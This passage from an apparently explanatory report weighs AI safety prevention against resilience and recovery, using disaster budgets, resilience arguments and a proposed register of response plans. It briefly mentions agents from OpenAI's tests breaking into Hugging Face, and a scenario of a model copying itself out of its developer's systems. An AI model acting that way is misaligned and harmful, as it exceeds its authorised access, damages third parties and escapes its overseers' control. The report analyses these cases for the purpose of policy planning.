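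The dikes therefore make the stockpile cheaper. But if the department that builds dikes takes the cost of stockpiling as fixed, and the stockpile already makes up for the whole loss, the department will see no benefit in making floods rarer and will build nothing. Ihori and McGuire find that, without coordination, spending on self-insurance can drive out self-protection completely. This result depends on the stockpile covering the loss at a fair price, which few real recovery plans do. Even so, a useful lesson for AI is that whoever pays for recovery should have some influence over prevention, which Hugging Face did not have over OpenAI's tests.

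### What disaster budgets show

Natural disasters provide better evidence than AI of how governments divide money between prevention and recovery. From 1985 to 2010, the US federal government spent 3 per cent of its disaster budget on preparedness and 97 per cent on relief, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021).

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tried to explain this imbalance by combining data on disaster damage and federal spending in 3,141 US counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending in their county but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all.

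Several differences between the two kinds of spending could explain the voters' behaviour. Most relief was direct payments, for example to farmers who had lost their crops, and the recipients knew who was in office when the money arrived. Preparedness spending mostly went to public goods such as flood protection, which may not prevent any damage until after the president has left office. Voters also can't see how bad a flood would have been without a new flood wall.

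Later research gives more reason to expect voters to support preparedness. Route Fifty reports findings that people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages, not because they have never experienced a disaster. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public support. It puts the damage avoided by each extra dollar spent on preparedness at $4 to $15.

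Even $4 would be a high return, but none of these figures gives the right split. The $15 is an average for projects that governments chose when they were spending very little on preparedness. The next dollar would probably earn less, and the return would keep falling as the budget grew. Healy and Malhotra say the best balance is hard to determine, but they are confident that the existing balance was far from the best.

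Healy and Malhotra's preparedness category also covers more than prevention. It includes training firefighters and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes, much of which helps people limit damage or recover. The damage-control drills on the *Samuel B. Roberts* would count as preparedness too. Their relief category includes payments that compensate people without restoring what they lost. The figures are therefore strong evidence for spending money before a disaster, but they don't show that preventing the hit is a better investment than preparing to recover from it.

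### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI policy should concentrate on resilience. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download.

They object that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh restrictions to maintain it. If the barrier failed anyway, perhaps because somebody stole a model, a society that had relied on it would have few other defences. They also argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so governments should prefer policies that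 help under many assumptions and avoid restricting people's freedom on disputed grounds.

Kapoor and Narayanan develop the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the same institute. After early computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, developers paid people to report software flaws, tested programs automatically and distributed repairs faster. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years and have mostly helped defenders. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. Both measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

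In naval terms, much of this is prevention. Screening a DNA order can stop an attack before it reaches anyone, and repairing a software flaw can keep an intruder out. Early-warning systems and incident reports contribute more to limiting damage and recovering from it. Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience broadly enough to cover all of these. They distinguish a shock, such as the theft of a model, from any resulting harm, which they want to make less likely and less severe. Their argument is mainly about where to put defences, so it gives only limited support to spending as much on recovery as on prevention.

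The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of their case. Hugging Face had to defend itself against agents whose owner it did not know, and analysed the attack with a freely available model after commercial ones had refused. But OpenAI could also have stopped 700 attacking agents at once by fixing its tests or its test environment. When one organisation is the source of a danger, prevention there can protect everybody else with less effort than they would need to protect themselves.

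Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect an easy transition. They warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and accept that temporarily limiting access to advanced models could give defenders time to prepare. Some of their proposals, such as encouraging competition and the open release of models, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. This reservation is important for anyone who thinks such a system is likely, because a society can't adapt after a loss it can't recover from.

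One can support resilience without seeing AI as an ordinary technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls that view deeply wrong, but accepts that the policy conclusions drawn from it may be right for other reasons, including the need to keep defences from falling behind attacks. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* argues on economic grounds that if AI accidents keep happening, firms and countries that cope with them well could overtake rivals that developed the technology first.

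### Planning for prevention to fail

AI developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention, unlike US disaster budgets. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that they focus on tests of dangerous capabilities, conditions for releasing a model and limits on its use. They say little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would work together if prevention failed.

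Mengesha accepts that prevention still has the highest expected value for existential risk, but asks where extra effort would now achieve the most. Even very reliable prevention eventually fails if people rely on it often enough. If a safeguard has an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each dangerous attempt, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through.

Mengesha blames the neglect on incentives. A company that prepares for emergencies may have to slow development or pay for capacity it seldom uses, while most of the benefit goes to others. Committing publicly to a plan also leaves the company less free to decide later. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. In experiments based on climate change, groups of players had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When they didn't know exactly how much was enough, cooperation collapsed,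 even among players who wanted it to succeed.

His remedy is a public register of response plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but doesn't improve itself further. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans that state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicting plans. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to public contracts or computing power, and those that failed to act on their plans could forfeit a bond.

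Working through such a scenario in advance might have shown Hugging Face that commercial AI models would refuse to help its investigators. Writing and comparing plans costs little compared with rebuilding a company's servers, so it could be worthwhile even if it helped only occasionally. But the register is still a proposal, and plans may be worth little without practice. Mengesha's scheme would update its scenarios after drills and real incidents, and the drills may be more useful than the filed plans.

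### Spending on AI resilience in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no published total for what governments and companies spent on AI resilience in 2025 or 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan call for heavy investment but don't name a sum. They consider Project Glasswing (Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws) and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient.

Total spending on resilience to AI harm would be hard to calculate even with full access to the accounts, because many of the preparations also protect against other risks. A hospital's backup generator would keep patients alive after an AI-related power cut, but the hospital probably bought it with storms in mind. A company that repairs a software flaw rarely needs to record whether it was worried about an AI agent or a human intruder. Counting all such spending would produce an enormous figure with little bearing on AI,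 while counting only projects labelled "AI resilience" would leave out some of the most useful preparations.

Payments after a harm, such as the Robodebt settlements, are easier to count because they have named recipients. But they compensate people for past harm, so they shouldn't be counted as investment in AI resilience.

Without a total for AI spending, nobody can tell whether it is as lopsided as the disaster budget, or in which direction. Mengesha's evidence that prevention dominates comes from policies and research, which may not reflect how money is spent. A useful account would list spending on prevention, damage limitation and recovery separately, and distinguish money spent before an incident from money spent afterwards. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the return on preparedness only because federal records listed each programme's spending by county.

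### When prevention postpones a worse failure

This report has so far treated prevention as a benefit whenever it makes a hit less likely. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that some safety measures could do harm by delaying a failure until AI is more powerful. They compare AI development to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

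Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to reject. They don't apply it to all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

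Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply, including the optimists' view that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires precision while destruction does not. Even if safety and danger stayed balanced on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous.

Others would accept that a failure is coming and try to reduce the damage. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures, such as developing a treatment for a virus, unless they speed up the development of more powerful AI. But they expect such measures to achieve little against a final catastrophe, because undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing a stone, but cancelling it takes extremely fine control. They make an exception for measures that serve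 two purposes. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall.

A third group looks beyond the first failure and hopes, for example, that people will learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same argument applies to every later climb, and that organisations may learn too slowly to keep up with AI.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Suppose a failure is certain without safety measures and does 10 units of harm, while with them it might never happen but would do 30 units if it did. The measures then reduce expected harm if they bring the chance of failure below one in three. Cappelen and colleagues would answer that making failures rarer only delays the first one. That is convincing if people keep building more powerful systems indefinitely, but much less so if they stop at some level or if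 safety eventually catches up.

The third premise is also open to doubt. One reader of Cappelen and colleagues points out that the main safety measure under discussion is a pause or halt in development, which is more like persuading the climber to stay at four feet than giving her chalk. Another observes that developers are rushing ahead without any promising way to align their systems. If the climber will keep going without chalk, withholding it may not make her fall from a lower height.

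The argument works best as a warning about safety measures whose main effect is to let a risky activity continue. OpenAI's repair of its package store in July 2026 had this effect on a small scale, because it let the company restart the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. A planner has to count both the intrusions such a repair prevents and what it allows to happen next to value it properly.
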